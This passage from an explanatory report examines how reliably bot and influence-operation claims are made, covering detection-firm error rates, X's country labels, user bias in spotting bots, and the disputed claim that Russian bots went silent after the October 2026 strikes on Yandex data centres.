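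Cyabra later studied Georgia's 2026 election for governor. It found that at times, including the week of a debate, up to one in four replies on X came from accounts it classed as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other in the same conversations. Cyabra did not determine who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States, or why they attacked both candidates.

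"Up to one in four" is a peak, so the share was lower at other times. It is also hard to infer the number of fake accounts from that figure. If 9,000 people each post one reply and 100 fake accounts each post 30, the fake accounts write a quarter of the 12,000 replies but make up only 1.1% of the accounts. Replies within seconds of each other are weak evidence of coordination during a televised debate, when thousands of people react to the same remark.

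The larger problem is that the reported figures came without error rates. The formula for correcting a count shows how much this matters. In the table, a firm's method is assumed to catch 90% of the fake replies or posts, while the share of genuine ones it wrongly flags varies.

| Genuine posts wrongly flagged | True share if 25% are flagged (Georgia) | True share if 44.5% are flagged (Cracker Barrel) |
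|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 43% |
| 20% | 7% | 35% |
| 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% | Impossible, because at least 40% would be flagged | 9% |

If the method wrongly flags a quarter of genuine replies, it would report the Georgia figure even if there were no fake accounts. A moderate error rate would cast less doubt on the Cracker Barrel figure. Even an error rate near 40% is plausible. In Yang and Menczer's tests, a detector of machine-written text flagged 41% of a random sample of Twitter accounts, apparently mostly by mistake.

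None of this shows that Cyabra or PeakMetrics was wrong, and both may have good methods. A firm has a commercial reason to keep the details of its detection method private, but it could still publish an error rate by having outsiders label a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts. Firms that sell protection against fake accounts benefit when the reported share of fakes is high, so clients and journalists have good reason to ask for such a test.

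### X's country labels

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account is based, using information such as IP addresses. Users soon found that several popular accounts that posted as patriotic Americans were labelled as based in Eastern Europe, Africa or South Asia. Some of these discoveries were probably correct, and outsiders had never before had location information for so many accounts.

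Some of the labels were also wrong. X quickly withdrew a separate label showing the country where an account was created, because the data were unreliable for some older accounts. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, acknowledged "rough edges" and promised that an update would bring accuracy close to 99.99%. Travel, VPNs and unusual internet connections can make the country shown misleading.

X's location label placed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, in Poland. Israel's foreign ministry accused him of faking his location, and he replied with a video of himself among ruined buildings in Gaza. Many people in Gaza connect through foreign mobile services, so the label may have recorded his connection accurately and still misled people about where he was.

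Mistakes matter more when people search for surprising labels. Suppose a million accounts on X present themselves as American, and 1% of them operate from abroad. X labels all the foreign accounts correctly but also gives a foreign label to 0.5% of the genuine Americans. That produces 10,000 correct foreign labels and 4,950 wrong ones, so about a third of the apparent impostors are Americans, even though 99.5% of all the labels are right.

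People can also fake the label. A widely shared image appeared to show that the US Department of Homeland Security's account was based in Israel. Bier and the department both said this was false and that X had not displayed a country for such government accounts.

### What ordinary users believe about bots

Most accusations come from ordinary users, who have neither detectors nor login records. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає*, published by Texty in October 2026, reported on the Indiana University experiments published in 2023. Participants who overestimated how common bots were tended also to overrate their own ability to recognise them and to think other people were more vulnerable. Exposure to bots during the experiments strengthened some of these biases.

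To show how the word "bot" can mislead, Texty's article mentions people who use it to dismiss a political opponent, but this example is not a result of the 2023 study. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots*, asking 656 people to tell bots from humans among Twitter profiles with political views. Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans.

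*Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!* (Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect when 151 people rated 24 Twitter accounts. Participants who knew Twitter well rated accounts they disagreed with as more bot-like than accounts they agreed with. The effect was not clear among participants less familiar with Twitter, so experience with a platform does not protect people from this mistake and may even encourage it.

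These experiments are fairly small and were done before language models became common. They are good evidence that political views influence whom people suspect, but they can't show how many accusations on social media are wrong. They also help explain why a story about Russian bots could spread so quickly in October 2026.

### How the Yandex claim spread

Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centres at Sasovo overnight on 7–8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October, according to America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026). Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, while Kaluga was partly damaged. Within a day of the third strike, people were reporting that supporters of Donald Trump, the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and Reform UK had gone quiet online. Graphika counted 6.3 million views for six of the most widely shared posts.

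Most people relied on a Cloudflare chart in which automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to 0.4% of its recent peak. The chart was authentic, but it covered only visits by web crawlers and similar software to websites that use Cloudflare's services, as Holnburger explained in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (2026). The Bulgarian outlet Mediapool reported on 15 October that Cloudflare itself had concluded that the outage proved almost nothing about Russian influence operations.

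Some media outlets nevertheless reported the claim as fact. The Ukrainian site InternetUA wrote on 12 October that the fall in traffic had sharply reduced the work of Russian disinformation bots. A version of the Cloudflare chart with Reform UK's logo added had 674,000 views, although the chart contained no data about the party.

A second graphic, which named no platform or source, showed activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then by 56%. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared it, commenting that it was telling if confirmed, and the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim. Jarosław Wolski, a Polish political scientist who had also shared it, later deleted his post and apologised, saying that the graphic had turned out to be AI-generated, as Facciani recounts.

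By then the claim was part of a debate about military strategy. *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections.

### What each test of the claim could detect

Graphika tested the claim on communities it was already following. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. During the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% from one week to the next.

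This is strong evidence against the viral graphic, since a fall of 56% would have left about 18,500 posts, but it is weak evidence about a small group of bots. If bots wrote 5% of the posts and all of them stopped, nobody could distinguish the 5% fall from normal weekly variation. Graphika partly addressed this by checking individual accounts, and found that the communities had kept their active accounts and heaviest posters.

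Kate Starbird of the University of Washington found no collapse in conversation about the AfD, and Facciani found no meaningful decline in posts containing polarising keywords on X and Meta's platforms. Both tests could have detected a large change but would have missed a small one.

Researchers who follow known networks could test the claim better, because they could look for smaller changes without genuine users' activity obscuring the bots'. The Ukrainian monitoring company LetsData found that the Russia-linked networks it tracks kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had spread fake copies of the German newspaper *Die Welt* was now promoting a fake version of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. Clemson University researchers who track political bot networks also found no real decline.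 Neither team could test networks it had not found.

Two Ukrainian studies did find declines. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, a government body, examined suspicious Facebook and Telegram accounts that posted on 26 topics in Ukraine between 6 and 12 October. The number of messages they posted fell by 83.6% on 8 October and by 42.6% on 12 October, Texty reported in *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу* ("What the strikes on Russian Yandex's data centres affected", 2026). The number of active accounts also fell. There was no sharp fall after the strike that damaged only the Kaluga centre.

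The accounts recovered quickly. Anait Khoperiia, the centre's acting head, told Glavcom in November that they had posted 2,231 messages on 9 October, 4,585 on 10 October and 4,711 on 11 October, more than before the first strike. Networks aimed at foreign audiences recovered in about 12 hours. She described the episode as a failure of automation, not the disappearance of the bots, and suggested that the operators had spare capacity or had moved to other servers.

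Her explanation is plausible, but the timing only partly supports it. Messages fell on the day the Sasovo centre stopped, as they should if the bots depended on it. But on 11 October, when the Vladimir centre stopped, the accounts posted the most messages of the three days she listed, and posting didn't fall until the next day.

The period also lasted only seven days, so it included just one Thursday and one Monday. A researcher would need data from several earlier weeks to know how much these accounts' activity normally changes. The daily totals were also small. If the centre measured the first fall from 7 October, the accounts posted fewer than about 750 messages on 8 October, and a problem with one program or one busy group could have changed the total a lot.

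Khoperiia also cited Cloudflare's observation that malicious traffic against one of its customers stopped coming from Yandex's cloud service after 8 October, then returned from other Russian hosts with the same technical fingerprints. This is good evidence that some attackers had used Yandex and moved elsewhere. But they were attacking a website, so it doesn't show that social media operators did the same.

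The other study, by the Ukrainian analysis group CAT-UA, found that pro-Kremlin messages on three of five topics fell on both 8 and 11 October, according to *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026). If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, independently of the others, three or more of the five would fall on both days about 10% of the time. News affects several topics at once, which makes such a coincidence more likely, although large falls would be more convincing than small ones. CAT-UA's second dip also came on 11 October, when the government centre's count was still rising.

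| Who looked | What they followed | Result | What they could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | AfD communities on two Sundays | 4% fewer posts | A brief interruption, or a small share of bots |
| Kate Starbird | Conversation about the AfD | No collapse | A small share of bots |
| LetsData | Russia-linked networks it already knew | Usual weekly rhythm | Unknown networks |
| Clemson University | Known political bot networks | No real decline | Unknown networks |
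| Centre for Countering Disinformation | Suspicious accounts on 26 topics in Ukraine | Two sharp, brief falls | Normal changes from week to week |
| CAT-UA | Pro-Kremlin messages on five topics | Falls on three topics | Other causes, such as news |

The results conflict less than they appear to. A network that failed for 12 hours on a Thursday would not affect a comparison of two Sundays, and a problem with Ukrainian-language accounts would not appear in data on German politics. Graphika also saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces, but those declines may have had nothing to do with bots, because the strikes disrupted internet services that real Russians use.

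The evidence counts strongly against a large or lasting silence in Western political communities, but it is consistent with a brief interruption of some accounts that post in Ukrainian or Russian. To confirm such an interruption, researchers would need counts for known accounts over many weeks, or proof that a named operation used Yandex's servers. America 2.0 had found no credible report linking a named operation to those servers by 12 October, and Russian operators often use networks outside Russia to hide their origin.

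Many people sincerely felt that social media had become friendlier. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, noted that much of the apparent support for the claim that Russian bots had gone silent came from such impressions, not measurements. Ranking algorithms may be one cause, since people posted cheerful messages about the missing bots, others responded, and the platforms showed everyone more cheerful messages. Threads had also changed its algorithm around the same time. Heer (2026), in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, worries that blaming foreign campaigns for hostility online makes it harder to deal with the platforms and local users responsible for much of it.

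### The error rates that can be calculated

In a few cases, both the number of claims and the number of known errors are available.

| Claims | Total | Known problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that Twitter attributed to the Internet Research Agency in October 2018 | 3,841 | 228 reassigned to Venezuela | 5.9% |
| Datasets on influence operations that Twitter published from 2018 to 2022 | 37 | At least one with a corrected operator | At least 2.7% |
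| Accounts that Hamilton 68 followed | 644 | 608 not registered in Russia | 94% |
| Accounts named as bots in reports of the British analysis | 2 | Both belonged to real people | 100% |

An average of these figures would be misleading. The first two describe the same mistake, once as a share of accounts and once as a share of datasets. The 94% is an error rate only for people who assumed every account on the list was Russian, which the Alliance had told them not to do. The 100% comes from two accounts whose owners were unusually visible and could easily prove they existed.

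The 5.9% is the most useful figure, but it applies to one collection and counts only the errors that Twitter itself found. Nothing in the public record shows what share of the misattributed accounts Twitter found. The true rate was about 12% if it found half of them, and about 59% if it found a tenth.

### Why known errors are only part of the total

A wrong attribution becomes known only if somebody discovers and publicises it. Losing an account takes away the easiest way to complain. People who post under pseudonyms may prefer to stay silent, especially if they criticise a government. Those who do come forward can prove that they are real people, but it is much harder to prove that nobody paid or directed them.

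Organisations also have reasons to keep errors quiet. Twitter's staff had serious doubts about Hamilton 68 for years, but the public learned of them only after the company changed owners. Most public attributions repeat an earlier one, so one mistake can spread through many reports, and a later correction may reach only some of them.

Investigators make the opposite mistake when they overlook an operation. Before 2017, several American news outlets quoted Jenna Abrams, a fictional American whose account the Internet Research Agency ran, as a real person. Overlooked operations can be counted only if someone later exposes them, as happened with this account.

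A platform that removed accounts only when its evidence was overwhelming would rarely accuse an innocent person, but it would miss many operations. A low rate of false attribution therefore doesn't show that a platform is good at telling operations from crowds.

"How often are attributions wrong?" can also mean two things. Suppose that in one year there are 10,000 genuine surges of similar posts, and that investigators label 100 surges as operations, 10 of them wrongly. Then 10% of the accusations are wrong, but only 0.1% of the genuine surges lead to a false accusation. Calculating the first rate would require a list of all accusations, and calculating the second would require a list of all genuine surges.

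There is no complete list of attributions or of genuine surges in online activity. Platforms and governments do not publish all their attributions, and nobody records the millions of times that one user calls another a bot. Genuine surges are even harder to count, because people seldom investigate a crowd that looks normal.

If platforms gave vetted investigators the secure access Smith and colleagues propose, the investigators could estimate the error rate of takedowns by re-examining a random sample of removed accounts. If they checked 300 accounts and found no errors, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the removals were wrong. They would have to judge each account without knowing why the platform removed it, and record any cases they could not decide.
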